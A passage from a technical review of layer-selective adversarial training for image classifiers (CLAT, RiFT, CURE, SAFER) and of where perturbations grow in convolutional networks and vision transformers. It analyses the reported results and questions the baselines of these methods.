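| FGSM with a random start | 42.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The same with LAP | 43.1% | 26.0% | 15.7% |
| FGSM with stronger initial noise | 44.2% | 30.3% | 18.6% |
| The same with LAP | 45.0% | 30.6% | 19.6% |
| PGD-10 | 46.4% | 33.1% | 22.0% |

LAP prevents the collapse, but so does stronger initial noise, which doesn't target particular layers. At these budgets, the stronger noise gives better results than LAP with an ordinary random start. The noise alone fails only at the extreme budget of 32/255, where adding LAP preserves a robust accuracy of 8.9%. The figures come from the final epoch without early stopping, so the zeros overstate how much robustness FGSM training would lose if it were stopped early.

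Changing how LAP spreads its perturbation across layers is a better test of the layer-wise explanation. At 16/255, a version without the emphasis on early layers reached only 12.5% under AutoAttack and reduced clean accuracy from 64.8% to 30.0%. Perturbing the first layer alone did not prevent the shortcuts. The cause therefore seems to lie in a group of early layers, and perturbing the late layers as strongly mainly interferes with ordinary learning.

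*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a University of Sydney thesis, reports that natural, robust and catastrophic overfitting share a tendency to over-memorise particular training patterns. This is compatible with these kinds of overfitting appearing at opposite ends of the network, because early filters can learn to cancel the regular pattern that a single-step attack adds to every image, while memorising the labels of individual images takes the larger capacity of the late layers.

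### Choosing layers to train

Late layers can overfit even though early layers need adversarial training most. Retraining experiments by Bakiskan and colleagues and by Craig and colleagues suggest that late layers need little adversarial training, but a standard run trains them for as many epochs as the rest. Once they have learned what is useful, they may go on to fit details of the training set.

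The right choice of layers then depends on the starting network. If it has only had natural training, the early and middle layers have to change, and a short period of adversarial training may be enough for the late ones. If it has already had adversarial training and stopped near its peak, training the late layers for much longer risks the decline that early stopping avoided. Freezing them, lowering their learning rate or averaging their weights would reduce that risk. A researcher who fine-tunes with single-step attacks to save time would instead need to restrain the early layers. However, Lin and colleagues trained whole networks from scratch, so their results don't show whether freezing the early layers would prevent the collapse or move it to later ones.

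Ranking layers by how much they enlarge a perturbation can lead to a different choice. In Gopal and colleagues' ResNet-50, the three layers that initially had the highest criticality index were all in the last third of the network, where robust overfitting is most likely. However, their method trains only a small share of the weights at a time, which leaves less capacity for memorisation than training all the rear layers would.

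## Does fine-tuning only the critical layers of a convolutional network help?

If a few layers still enlarge perturbations after adversarial training, training just those layers further might improve robustness without the overfitting that comes from training the whole network. Gopal and colleagues do this with CLAT (criticality-leveraged adversarial training), which defines a susceptible layer as one that enlarges the perturbation. On six convolutional networks, CLAT raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD by 1.2 to 3.2 percentage points, and it also raised clean accuracy. These gains are small enough that the choice of baseline matters a great deal, and control experiments give conflicting results on how much of the gain comes from choosing the right layers. Two other methods, RiFT and CURE, use different rules to choose what to train.

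### How CLAT works

CLAT starts with about 50 epochs of PGD adversarial training on the whole network. The perturbation budget is 0.03, slightly below 8/255, and each attack takes ten steps of 0.007. CLAT then attacks one small batch of images, computes each layer's criticality index (how much the perturbation grows from the previous layer), and freezes all but the highest-ranked layers. Gopal and colleagues tried different numbers of layers and settled on about 5% of them. That is five layers in DenseNet-121, three in ResNet-50, two in WideResNet-34-10, and one each in VGG-19 and ResNet-18.

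The selected layers, S, then train for ten epochs to minimise

average over (x, y) of L(F(x), y) + λ · L_C(S),

where

L_C(S) = average over x of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of Σ ‖Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)‖₂ ], where the sum Σ runs over the layers i in S.

The first part is the ordinary classification loss on clean images, which keeps the network accurate. The second part, weighted by λ, is the largest total change that a permitted perturbation can cause in the outputs of the selected layers. To find that perturbation, the trainer runs a PGD-style attack on the hidden outputs instead of the class scores. After ten epochs, the trainer ranks all the layers again and may select different ones. The CLAT phase usually lasts 50 epochs, although some experiments use 70 epochs of ordinary adversarial training and 30 of CLAT.

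The second part of the loss is a proxy for the criticality index. When only layer i is trained, the weakness of the layer before it stays constant, so reducing the change at layer i also reduces its index. This is no longer exact when several layers are trained together, because training layer 34 of a ResNet-50, for example, alters the input to layer 41.

The formula contains no classification loss on attacked images. CLAT therefore differs from ordinary adversarial training in both its loss and the layers it trains, so comparing the two cannot show how much each difference affects robustness.

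The loss also depends on the scale of a layer's outputs, as the index does, so fine-tuning can reduce it just by shrinking all those outputs. If a normalisation layer then restores the scale, the network is no more robust than before, but the next layer's index should jump. In the ResNet-50, however, the layers directly after the first three selected (34, 41 and 48) did not enter the top three at the next ranking, which suggests that this is a minor problem there.

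CLAT does not save training time: an epoch on DenseNet-121 took 69 seconds, compared with 67 for ordinary adversarial training.

### Results under PGD

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 under PGD-10 at 0.03. PGD-AT is ordinary adversarial training of all layers.

| Network | Clean, PGD-AT | Clean, CLAT | Robust, PGD-AT | Robust, CLAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.4% | 83.8% | 56.4% | 59.5% |
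| DenseNet-121 | 80.1% | 81.0% | 58.2% | 60.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.4% | 79.9% | 50.4% | 52.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 81.5% | 83.9% | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 87.4% | 89.0% | 55.4% | 57.1% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 93.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |

The number of attack steps is uncertain. Gopal and colleagues label their main results PGD-20, but elsewhere they label several of the same figures PGD-10, which matches their description of the set-up. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 improved from 33.2% to 36.9% under an attack that they also labelled inconsistently, as PGD-10 in their 2024 preprint and PGD-20 in the published version.

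Clean and robust accuracy rarely rise together, since most defences raise robust accuracy but lower clean accuracy. Less overfitting would explain why both rose here, and so would the loss, which includes clean images directly.

The largest gain was on a PreAct ResNet-18 trained with a fast single-step method. CLAT raised its robust accuracy from 45.6% to 52.1%, but used a stronger attack than the original training had. When CLAT also used a fast attack, robust accuracy reached 49.6%.

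CLAT also improved networks trained with methods that already reduce robust overfitting. It raised the robust accuracy of a PreAct ResNet-18 trained with adversarial weight perturbation from 55.4% to 58.4% under PGD-10. This gain is better evidence for CLAT than a gain over plain adversarial training, which leaves more room for improvement.

### Does it matter which layers are trained?

Gopal and colleagues compared fine-tuning the critical layers with other choices. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 0.03, first under PGD-10 and then under AutoAttack.

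| Layers trained | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest index, re-ranked (CLAT) | 60.6%, 49.9% | 59.5%, 49.5% | 55.4%, 42.9% |
| Lowest index | 59.3%, 48.8% | 57.0%, 47.1% | 54.0%, 40.9% |
| All layers (PGD-AT) | 58.2%, 47.6% | 56.4%, 46.2% | 53.6%, 40.5% |
| Highest index, never re-ranked | 57.0%, 47.1% | 54.2%, 46.1% | – |
| Random, redrawn during training | 51.4%, 39.8% | 51.4%, 40.3% | 51.0%, 33.5% |

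Fine-tuning randomly chosen layers did worse than plain adversarial training, by 3 to 7 points under PGD and 6 to 8 under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy also fell, to between 78% and 79%. Training fewer layers therefore doesn't produce the gain by itself, and Gopal and colleagues take this as proof that the index identifies the critical layers.

Results from training the layers with the lowest criticality index weaken that conclusion. These layers should be the worst choice, yet training them with the same loss still beat plain adversarial training in all three networks. The improvement was between a fifth and a half of CLAT's gain, depending on the network and the attack. Selecting layers by the index added the rest, which was 1.4 to 2.5 points under PGD.

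A random draw mixes high-index and low-index layers, so its result should fall between the two extremes. Instead, it is 3 to 8 points below the lower one under PGD. The index could explain this only if layers in the middle of the ranking were much worse choices than those at either end, which the theory does not predict. A difference in set-up is more likely. Gopal and colleagues chose the best number of layers separately for each approach when comparing the extremes, and they may not have tuned the random control in the same way. The comparison between the highest and lowest index is more informative because fewer things differ between the two conditions.

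Keeping the original critical layers throughout also did worse than plain adversarial training, although by less than half a point under AutoAttack. In the ResNet-50, it did worse than training the layers with the lowest index. Gopal and colleagues attribute the poor results to overfitting in the few layers that kept training. The results also count against the simple idea that a network has a fixed set of weak layers and needs only those repaired. CLAT trained seven different layers across the three rankings the paper lists for the ResNet-50, so over a whole run it changes a larger share of the weights than the 3.4% it trains at one time.

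The number of layers selected also matters. Clean and robust accuracy peaked at the same number, and CLAT outperformed the baseline with up to about 10% of the layers selected. CLAT's loss alone therefore does not explain the gain. If it did, training more layers with that loss should have worked at least as well.

The CIFAR-100 controls are less reliable. The ResNet-18 figures are identical to those for VGG-19 elsewhere in the paper, and DenseNet-121's robust accuracy is 33.2% in one place and 44.1% in another for what appears to be the same experiment.

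### Why the selected layers are not simply the early ones

In Siddiqui and Breuel's retraining experiments, networks stayed fragile unless their early layers had been adversarially trained. CLAT's rankings look different. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its top five layers are 11, 10, 4, 2 and 12, and it begins by training only layer 11. If the numbers count convolutions starting from the image, layers 2 and 4 are in the first stage and layers 10 to 12 are in the third. The selected layer's size fits this numbering, since it has about 590,000 weights, as does a 3 × 3 convolution with 256 input and 256 output channels, and ResNet-18 has such layers only in its third stage.

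All six networks have at least one of their first three layers in the top five, but the highest-ranked layer is usually much deeper. The top five layers are 26, 1, 30, 3 and 28 in WideResNet-34-10, and 4, 17, 1, 59 and 62 in WideResNet-70-16.

The starting point probably explains much of the difference. CLAT ranks the layers after 50 epochs of adversarial training, and Bakiskan and colleagues found that such training limits the growth of perturbations most noticeably in the early layers. By then, the early layers may have had most of the adversarial training they need. The index reflects only the growth that remains, so these layers may no longer stand out even if training them was essential at the start. One could test this by computing the same index before any adversarial training and checking whether the early layers rank first.

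CLAT relies heavily on its starting point. When Gopal and colleagues applied it to networks trained only on clean images, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached 34.5% for ResNet-18, 35.7% for ResNet-50 and 40.1% for WideResNet-34-10. These figures are 15 to 21 points lower than after ordinary adversarial training. When they started CLAT from random weights, it eventually overtook ordinary adversarial training but learned much more slowly. They suggest that criticality emerges only during adversarial training.

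The result for ResNet-18 is still surprisingly high, given that CLAT trains only one layer of that network at a time. When Bakiskan and colleagues adversarially retrained a single layer of a naturally trained ResNet, robust accuracy never exceeded 10%, whichever layer they chose. CLAT may do better because it can move to another layer every ten epochs, which lets improvements accumulate, and because it starts from the layer's existing weights instead of new random ones. These networks are also worth checking for gradient masking, which could inflate the result, since CLAT's loss acts on hidden features.

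The layers selected later in training are often closer to the image. In the ResNet-18, CLAT trained layer 11 from epoch 70, kept it at epoch 80 and switched to layer 4 at epoch 90. In DenseNet-121, the selection changed from layers 39, 14, 1, 3 and 88 to layers 1, 5, 88, 2 and 15. However, Gopal and colleagues found no consistent trend towards early or late layers, and three networks are too few to establish one.

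The index's bias towards layers that reduce the number of values could also distort the rankings. In a ResNet-18, it affects the first convolution of the second, third and fourth stages. If the numbering starts at 1, these are layers 6, 10 and 14, and only layer 10 is in the top five for CIFAR-10. If it starts at 0, they are layers 5, 9 and 13, and none is in the top five. The bias therefore explains little of the CIFAR-10 ranking. The CIFAR-100 ranking (12, 9, 5, 2 and 13) contains all three layers if the numbering starts at 0.

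### RiFT trains the layer that matters least

In 2023, Zhu, Hu and colleagues proposed the reverse approach in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*. They assume that an adversarially trained network has spare capacity in layers that contribute little to its robustness. Their method, RiFT, fine-tunes one such layer on clean images to recover some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training.

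To find the layer, they measure how much the adversarial loss can rise when one layer's weights change slightly, a property also called layer sharpness. With θᵢ for the weights of layer i and R for the average loss under attack, their measure, module robust criticality, is

MRCᵢ = max over ‖Δθᵢ‖ ≤ 0.1 · ‖θᵢ‖ of [ R(θ + Δθᵢ) − R(θ) ].

The measure perturbs one layer's weights in the most harmful direction, by up to a tenth of their norm, while all other layers stay fixed. Because this limit is proportional to the norm, rescaling a layer does not change its score, which is an advantage over the criticality index.

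Computing this exactly would require attacking every image again each time the weights change. Zhu and colleagues instead create the attacked images once with PGD-10, then change the layer's weights by gradient ascent to raise the loss on those images. The result can be too low because an attacker could adapt to the changed weights.

In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the least critical layer was the last convolution of the second stage. The worst weight change found there raised the loss by 0.09 and lowered robust accuracy by 2.9 points. The most critical layer was the first convolution in the last block of the fourth stage, where the worst change found raised the loss by 12.94 and lowered robust accuracy by 53 points, to almost zero.

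This ranking contradicts the retraining results. In Bakiskan and colleagues' similar ResNet, retraining the convolution in the least critical position on clean images lowered robust accuracy by 17 points, while retraining the one in the most critical position lowered it by 11. A layer can evidently be very sensitive to the worst possible change in its weights and still tolerate ordinary retraining fairly well. CLAT's index ranks the layers differently again, with none of its top five for ResNet-18 in the fourth stage.

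RiFT freezes everything except the least critical layer and trains that layer on clean images for ten epochs at a low learning rate. It then mixes the old and new weights,

θ_α = (1 − α) · θ_AT + α · θ_FT,

where θ_AT are the weights after adversarial training and θ_FT those after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues choose the α that gives the highest clean accuracy without lowering robust accuracy by more than 0.1 points. It was usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

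They prove that no change within the limit on Δθᵢ can raise the adversarial loss by more than MRCᵢ. This follows directly from the definition of MRCᵢ, and fine-tuning can exceed the limit anyway. In practice, the mixing step protects robustness by checking it directly.

The table gives their results under PGD-10 at 8/255, averaged over three runs.

| Network and dataset | Clean, before | Clean, after | Robust, before | Robust, after |
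|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 81.5% | 83.4% | 53.6% | 53.7% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 84.2% | 85.4% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 87.4% | 87.9% | 55.4% | 55.4% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 57.1% | 58.7% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | 62.4% | 64.6% | 31.7% | 31.6% |

RiFT improves clean accuracy and leaves robust accuracy unchanged. Accuracy on images with natural corruptions such as blur and fog also rose by about 0.6 to 2 points in these cases. On CIFAR-10, the clean gains were smaller for ResNet-18 networks trained with TRADES (0.3 points) or adversarial weight perturbation (0.4 points). Zhu and colleagues started from the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on the test set, so the baseline already includes early stopping. But they also chose the fine-tuned weights by test accuracy, which makes the clean gains look slightly larger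 than they are.

To check the choice of layer, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the most critical layer of the ResNet-18 in the same way. Clean accuracy was nearly the same, at 83.4%, but robust accuracy fell to 52.5%. Fine-tuning the two least critical layers together also reduced robust accuracy to 52.5%, so adding a second supposedly redundant layer removed the advantage of fine-tuning only the least critical one. They note that the criticality measure is calculated for one layer at a time and may not apply to combinations.

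The comparison may also be uneven. The mixing rule never accepts a drop of more than 0.1 points, and α = 0 would always satisfy it, so the 52.5% figures cannot have come from that rule. If only the result for the least critical layer used mixing, some of that layer's 1.2-point advantage comes from the mixing rather than the layer.

### CURE chooses individual weights

In *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training*, Gowda, Zonooz and Arani (2024) began by training a ResNet-18 naturally on CIFAR-10, then reinitialising one or more of its four stages and training only those adversarially. Training only the first stage lowered both clean and robust accuracy. Training the second and third stages worked best, and they report that it beat full adversarial training on both measures and kept robust accuracy fairly stable during long training. Training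 the third and fourth stages led to robust overfitting.

These results agree with two earlier findings, that adversarial training is particularly important for the second stage of a ResNet and that the late stages tend to overfit. They are also some of the better evidence that a fixed choice of layers can work when the network starts from natural training.

Their method, CURE, works with individual weights instead of whole stages. It gives each weight w a score,

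RGP(w) = α · ‖∂L(x)/∂w‖ + (1 − α) · ‖∂L(x + δ)/∂w‖,

which combines how strongly the loss on clean images and the loss on attacked images depend on that weight. The balance α is between 0.1 and 0.3 in their experiments, so attacked images count for more. At each training step, CURE leaves the lowest-scoring weights in every layer unchanged. The share is 30% for ResNet-18 and 50% for WideResNet-34-10, so this is much less selective than CLAT.

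Like the random-forgetting method of Ramkumar and colleagues, CURE uses a second network with averaged weights and a loss term that keeps the two networks' predictions similar. Gowda and colleagues tested the two components separately on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, using training attacks at 8/255.

| Components | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 82.4% | 52.8% | 48.4% |
| Weight selection only | 81.3% | 53.2% | 49.1% |
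| Averaged network only | 83.3% | 51.6% | 47.4% |
| Both | 86.8% | 54.9% | 49.7% |

Selection alone raised accuracy by 0.4 points under PGD and 0.7 under AutoAttack but lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points. Only the combination clearly improved results, mostly in clean accuracy. Freezing a random 30% of the weights instead would show whether the score itself contributes anything.

Freezing more weights mainly helps clean accuracy. When Gowda and colleagues cut the share of frozen weights from 30% to 10%, clean accuracy fell from 86.8% to 85.2% and robust accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 54.9% to 55.7%. This makes sense for a network that starts from natural training, because the frozen weights preserve what it learned from clean images.

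### How strong are the baselines?

CLAT's gains of 1 to 3 points are meaningful only if the networks it started from were trained and tested in the same way, which is doubtful for two of them. Gopal and colleagues list the same CIFAR-10 results for ordinary adversarial training as Zhu and colleagues, to two decimal places: 81.46% clean and 53.63% robust for ResNet-18, and 87.41% and 55.40% for WideResNet-34-10. But the two groups describe different budgets, learning rate schedules and numbers of epochs. Independent training runs are unlikely to agree so closely on four figures, so the baselines probably came from Zhu and colleagues' earlier paper.

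If so, the attack on the baseline (8/255) was slightly stronger than the attack on CLAT (0.03). The difference is only about 0.35/255, but the ResNet-18 loses an average of 3.5 points per 1/255 between a budget of 0 and 8/255, so the smaller budget could account for about 1.2 points of CLAT's 1.7-point gain. The gains for ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 are larger and are not affected, since Zhu and colleagues did not test those networks.

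The comparison with RiFT has a related discrepancy. For WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-100, Gopal and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 62.35% for RiFT and 62.38% for CLAT. Zhu and colleagues report 62.35% as the accuracy before RiFT and 64.56% after it. By those figures, RiFT's clean accuracy is about 2 points higher than CLAT's, and its robust accuracy is 0.4 points lower.

Comparing CLAT with early-stopped adversarial training is a harder test. Gopal and colleagues describe their results at epoch 100 as early-stopped, because ordinary adversarial training levels off between epochs 80 and 100 and then declines, but they stopped at a fixed epoch instead of choosing the best checkpoint on held-out images. CLAT remained ahead in a fairer check, in which they cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value at epoch 70 for both methods and trained a WideResNet-34-10 to epoch 150.

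Results from other work suggest that the baselines are weak, at least under AutoAttack. Gowda and colleagues report 48.2% accuracy for the best checkpoint of an adversarially trained PreAct ResNet-18 and 42.5% for the last. CLAT's ResNet-18 reached 42.9%, at a slightly smaller perturbation budget. For WideResNet-34-10, the best checkpoint of ordinary adversarial training reached 53.4%, compared with 52.9% for CLAT and 52.1% for CURE. Training settings differ between these papers, and CLAT might also improve a stronger starting network, as it did with adversarial weight perturbation under PGD. But on these two architectures, its published AutoAttack results are no better than those of ordinary adversarial training with early stopping.

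*SAFER*, a later paper from the same group (Gopal, Yang and colleagues, 2025), adds to the uncertainty. It lists a robust accuracy of 57.40% for WideResNet-34-10 after ordinary adversarial training and 57.11% after CLAT. The CLAT paper gives the same 57.11% for CLAT but 55.40% for ordinary training. CLAT therefore raises robust accuracy by 1.7 points in the CLAT paper but lowers it by 0.3 points in *SAFER*.

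A copying error is the most likely explanation. The two baseline figures differ in one digit, and so do the two papers' figures for RiFT on both WideResNet-34-10 (55.01% and 55.41%) and ResNet-18 (54.65% and 53.65%). The text of *SAFER* also says that the earlier layer-selective methods improve robust accuracy in convolutional networks, which fits the lower baseline. Another group could resolve this by starting every method from the same early-stopped checkpoint and testing them all at 8/255.

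## Do vision transformers have weak layers, and does tuning them help?

CLAT chooses layers by comparing how much neighbouring layers change under attack. Gopal and colleagues found that this comparison does not carry over to vision transformers, so they developed SAFER, which defines a susceptible layer as one prone to overfitting and estimates this from the layer's weights instead of its outputs. On CIFAR-10, SAFER raised the robust accuracy of a small transformer by 20 percentage points under PGD-20, but only about 3 of those points came from choosing the right layers. In other studies of where perturbations grow in transformers, several results point to the early blocks.

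### Where perturbations grow

In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) followed attacked images through a naturally trained ViT-B, whose 12 blocks they number from 0 to 11. They focused on the class token, an extra vector that the network processes along with the patches and passes to the classifier. They altered each of 500 ImageNet images until its final class token resembled that of a randomly chosen target image. After every block, they measured the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked tokens, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

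The tokens stayed close in blocks 0 to 2, drifted apart in blocks 3 to 8 and separated sharply in blocks 9 to 11. The gradual change in the middle blocks is more informative than the difference at the end, which the attack guarantees because it aims to make the final token resemble another image's.

Within the blocks, the feed-forward outputs diverged first, and the attention outputs diverged strongly in the last three blocks. The running total, to which each part adds its output, stayed more similar than either. Islam and colleagues suggest that the shortcuts preserve information from the original image, but the similarity would also stay high if each output were small compared with the total. For example, if the running total is (10, 0) and an attack changes a block's output from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the two outputs have a similarity of 0, but the new totals, (11, 0) and (10, 1), have a similarity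 of 0.995.

A change that is most visible near the output may still have started early, because every later block can enlarge it. If Δ is a small change in the output of block l of 12, the change at the end is roughly

J₁₂ · J₁₁ · … · Jₗ₊₁ · Δ,

where each J is the matrix of derivatives of one later block. *Later Is Better* (2026), a paper on removing patches to save computation, measured this growth in DeiT-S, a 12-block transformer with the same basic design as ViT. Changes introduced in early blocks grew most, and the growth fell almost steadily with depth. The pattern was stronger on corrupted images than on clean ones. If corruption raises the limit on every block's amplification by 10%, the limit for a change made in block 1 rises by a factor of 1.1¹¹, or about 2.9, but the limit for a change made in block 11 rises by only 1.1. An adversarial perturbation might grow differently, since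 the experiment did not include any attacks.

Islam and colleagues tested the role of the early blocks with a defence called NeuroShield-ViT. It finds hidden values that are among the most important for attacked images but not for clean ones, and multiplies them by a small factor such as 0.1. On 100 ImageNet classes, this raised ViT-B's accuracy under the PGD-100 attack from 11.7% to 71.3% and lowered its clean accuracy from 88.0% to 85.7%. Damping values in block 0 alone was enough for high accuracy. When the researchers instead started from the last block and added earlier ones, accuracy stayed near zero until they reached about block 3.

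However, they appear to have computed the attacks on the undamped network. An attacker fits a perturbation to one particular network, so many changes near the input could make it fail, while a change near the output may come too late to stop it. An attacker who knew about the damping would run PGD on the damped network and might find a perturbation that still works. The comparison with adversarial training, which reached 27.5% under the same attack, is also weak because they trained that baseline on only about 200 images.

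### Blur and noise

Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, tracked the probability of the correct class after each block of a ViT-B/16, before and after fine-tuning. They computed it by applying the network's final classifier to each block's class token. Despite the title, they used only Gaussian blur and Gaussian noise, not worst-case attacks. They fine-tuned separate copies of the network on 10,000 ImageNet images, training each copy on one type of corruption at one of three strengths.

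All the copies began with about the same probability for the correct class, but those fine-tuned on the strongest corruption tended to overtake the others in the middle or late blocks. Among images that a network classified correctly at some block, the fine-tuned copies reached the right answer earlier than the original. Accuracy on new blurred images rose from 64.9% to 75.3% after fine-tuning on the strongest blur. Training on blur did not help with noise, nor did training on noise help with blur.

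These results do not show that the changes were in the middle and late blocks. An improvement in an early block might raise the probability only after later blocks had processed its output. The final classifier can also miss information that an early block represents in a different form, which is why Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a separate read-out for each layer. Blur and noise also don't target a network's weaknesses, so the experiment can't show which blocks must change to resist an attack.

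### Moving robust parts into an ordinary network

A more direct way to find the layers that supply robustness is to copy them from a robust model into an ordinary one. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, did this with CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with short text descriptions of the classes. They gradually replaced the parts of ordinary CLIP with those of an adversarially fine-tuned version called FARE, starting with the parts closest to the image input. On Caltech256, a dataset of object photographs, replacing only the layer that turns image patches into vectors raised robust accuracy from 0% to 55.0%. Replacing the attention part of the first block as well raised it to 80.7%, and the remaining parts added little. They describe the attack as AutoAttack at 4/255.

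Both transplanted parts had changed in ways that could weaken a perturbation. FARE's patch layer responded more to coarse patterns than to fine detail. Its first attention part gave nearly the same output whatever the image; the average cosine similarity between its output for a plain white image and its outputs for 500 random images was 0.95, compared with 0.37 in ordinary CLIP.

The accuracies look too high, though. Nie and colleagues also tested TeCoA, another adversarially fine-tuned CLIP, on 16 datasets. Its average accuracy was 49.6% on clean images, 48.7% under PGD at 1/255 and 48.4% at 4/255. Robust accuracy normally falls considerably as the allowed perturbation grows. Putting a fixed blur in front of ordinary CLIP, without any training, gave 57.5% on Caltech256, which is surprising because an attacker could use coarse patterns that pass through the blur.

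One possible explanation is that they computed the attacks on ordinary CLIP and then tested the other networks on the resulting images. In that case, the transplant experiment would have the same weakness as the NeuroShield test, since replacing the first layer can make a perturbation designed for the old one less effective. The 55.0% and 80.7% would then overstate how much robustness the early layers provide.

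Two other findings do not depend on the attack. Adversarial fine-tuning changed the first block so much that its output no longer closely resembled that of any block in ordinary CLIP. Clean accuracy on Flowers102, a set of flower photographs not used in the fine-tuning, gradually fell as more of the network came from FARE. This is a reason not to fine-tune the late blocks if the network has to handle new kinds of images.

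### How SAFER scores a layer

Gopal and colleagues argue that the attention and feed-forward parts of a transformer block are too different to compare their outputs directly. The feed-forward part, for example, usually expands each patch's vector fourfold and then shrinks it again. This difference is a problem for CLAT's criticality index. SAFER instead measures how much each layer can affect the loss, which is defined the same way for every layer.

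With Rₓ(θ) for the loss on the attacked version of image x, the sharpness of layer i is

γᵢ = sum over x of [ max over ‖Δθᵢ‖₂ ≤ ρ of Rₓ(θ + Δθᵢ) − Rₓ(θ) ].

SAFER's measure, like RiFT's, is the largest rise in the loss that a small change in one layer's weights can cause. SAFER limits the length of that change to ρ. But RiFT trains the lowest-scoring layer on clean images, while SAFER trains the highest-scoring layers on attacked images.

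Finding the maximum for every layer would take a lot of computation, so Gopal and colleagues use a first-order approximation,

Rₓ(θ + Δθᵢ) ≈ Rₓ(θ) + Δθᵢ · gᵢ(x),

where gᵢ(x) is the gradient of the loss with respect to layer i's weights. The product is largest when Δθᵢ points along the gradient and has the full length ρ, which makes it ρ · ‖gᵢ(x)‖₂. Because ρ is the same for all layers, it does not affect the ranking, and the score reduces to the sum of the gradient norms.

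One backward pass yields the gradients for all layers, but an ordinary pass sums them over the images in a batch, so opposing gradients cancel before their norms are taken. The computed score may therefore differ from the one the formula defines. Even so, layers 11 and 10 of DeiT-Tiny (a smaller version of DeiT-S) were the top two at every batch size from 50 to 500 images, on both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. With 50 CIFAR-10 images, the ranking took 7.2 seconds, compared with about 290 seconds for an epoch of adversarial training.

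After about 50 epochs of adversarial training, SAFER freezes all but the sharpest 5% or so of the layers, which leaves two of 36 in DeiT-Tiny and ViT-S. It trains the unfrozen layers with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM shifts the weights by a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This favours weights whose close neighbours also have a low loss. SAFER ranks the layers again every ten epochs. An epoch takes only about 3% longer than in ordinary adversarial training because SAFER does not attack the images again after shifting the weights.

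The link between sharpness and overfitting comes from a theorem behind SAM. With high probability, the gap between test loss and training loss is at most the sharpness of the whole network plus a term that depends on the size of its weights. This is only an upper limit, so a sharp network can still generalise well. The theorem also doesn't divide the gap among layers, so it doesn't prove that the sharpest layer overfits most.

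The positions of the selected layers raise further doubts. If the 36 layers are three from each of the 12 blocks, layers 10 and 11 of DeiT-Tiny are both in the fourth block, whether the numbering starts at 0 or 1. Its five sharpest layers are all in blocks 3 to 6, and those of ViT-S range from block 2 to block 9. Most evidence on robust overfitting in convolutional networks points to late layers. Transformers may overfit in different places, or the sharpness score may measure something other than overfitting.

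### Is a gradient norm comparable between layers?

A gradient norm measures how fast the loss can rise, and the loss can fall just as fast in the opposite direction. The layer with the highest SAFER sharpness score is therefore also the one where a small training step of a given length can reduce the adversarial loss most. Fine-tuning it may help because the layer was undertrained rather than because it was about to overfit, and the first-order score can't distinguish these two explanations.

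Like the criticality index, the score depends on how the network is parameterized. The attention part multiplies each patch's vector by a set of value weights, averages the results over patches, and transforms the average with a set of output weights. Multiplying the value weights by 5 and dividing the output weights by 5 leaves all class scores unchanged, but it makes the gradient norm of the value weights five times smaller and that of the output weights five times larger. If the two norms were 0.3 and 0.2, they become 0.06 and 1.0, so the output weights rank first instead of the value weights.

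*Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) describes the same problem in SAM and a remedy called ASAM, which lets weights change in proportion to their size. RiFT's measure does something similar for whole layers. Applying this to SAFER would mean multiplying each gradient norm by the norm of the layer's weights. If the value and output weights in the example had norms of 10 and 4, their scores would be 3.0 and 0.8 before and after the rescaling. *Towards Efficient and Scalable Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022) also adjusts SAM layer by layer, using the ratio of the weight norm to the gradient norm.

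Layer size also affects the gradient norm. If every weight in a layer of N weights has a gradient of size e, the layer's gradient norm is e√N, so larger layers look sharper. In a standard transformer block, the feed-forward part has eight times as many weights as the attention part's output matrix, so at equal gradients per weight its gradient norm would be √8, or 2.8, times as high. The criticality index has the opposite bias, toward smaller layers.

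Researchers disagree on whether to divide sensitivity scores by the number of weights. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) does this for the curvature of the loss in each CLIP block, to avoid inflated scores for large matrices, and still finds more than tenfold differences between blocks. Huang, Deng and Pang (2026), in *Gradient-Energy Guided Block-Wise Perturbations for Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, use the undivided total. They argue that it shows how sensitive each part of the network is when all layers share one limit on the length of a weight change.

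That reasoning suits SAFER's definition, which allows every layer a change of the same total length. But the ranking still depends on where one layer ends and the next begins. For example, two neighbouring layers with gradient norms of 3 and 4 both rank below a layer with a norm of 4.5. If they are counted as a single layer, their norm is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and they rank above it.

The first-order score also ignores curvature. Huang and colleagues write the rise in the loss from a step of length r along a layer's gradient as approximately

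r · ‖g‖ + ½ · r² · c,

where c is the curvature in that direction (they leave out interactions between layers). Suppose r is 0.05, layer A has a gradient norm of 0.1 and a curvature of 100, and layer B has a gradient norm of 0.3 and a curvature of 1. The loss rises by 0.13 for A and by about 0.016 for B, but SAFER's score ranks B higher. This matters most late in training, when gradients are small and the curvature term can dominate.

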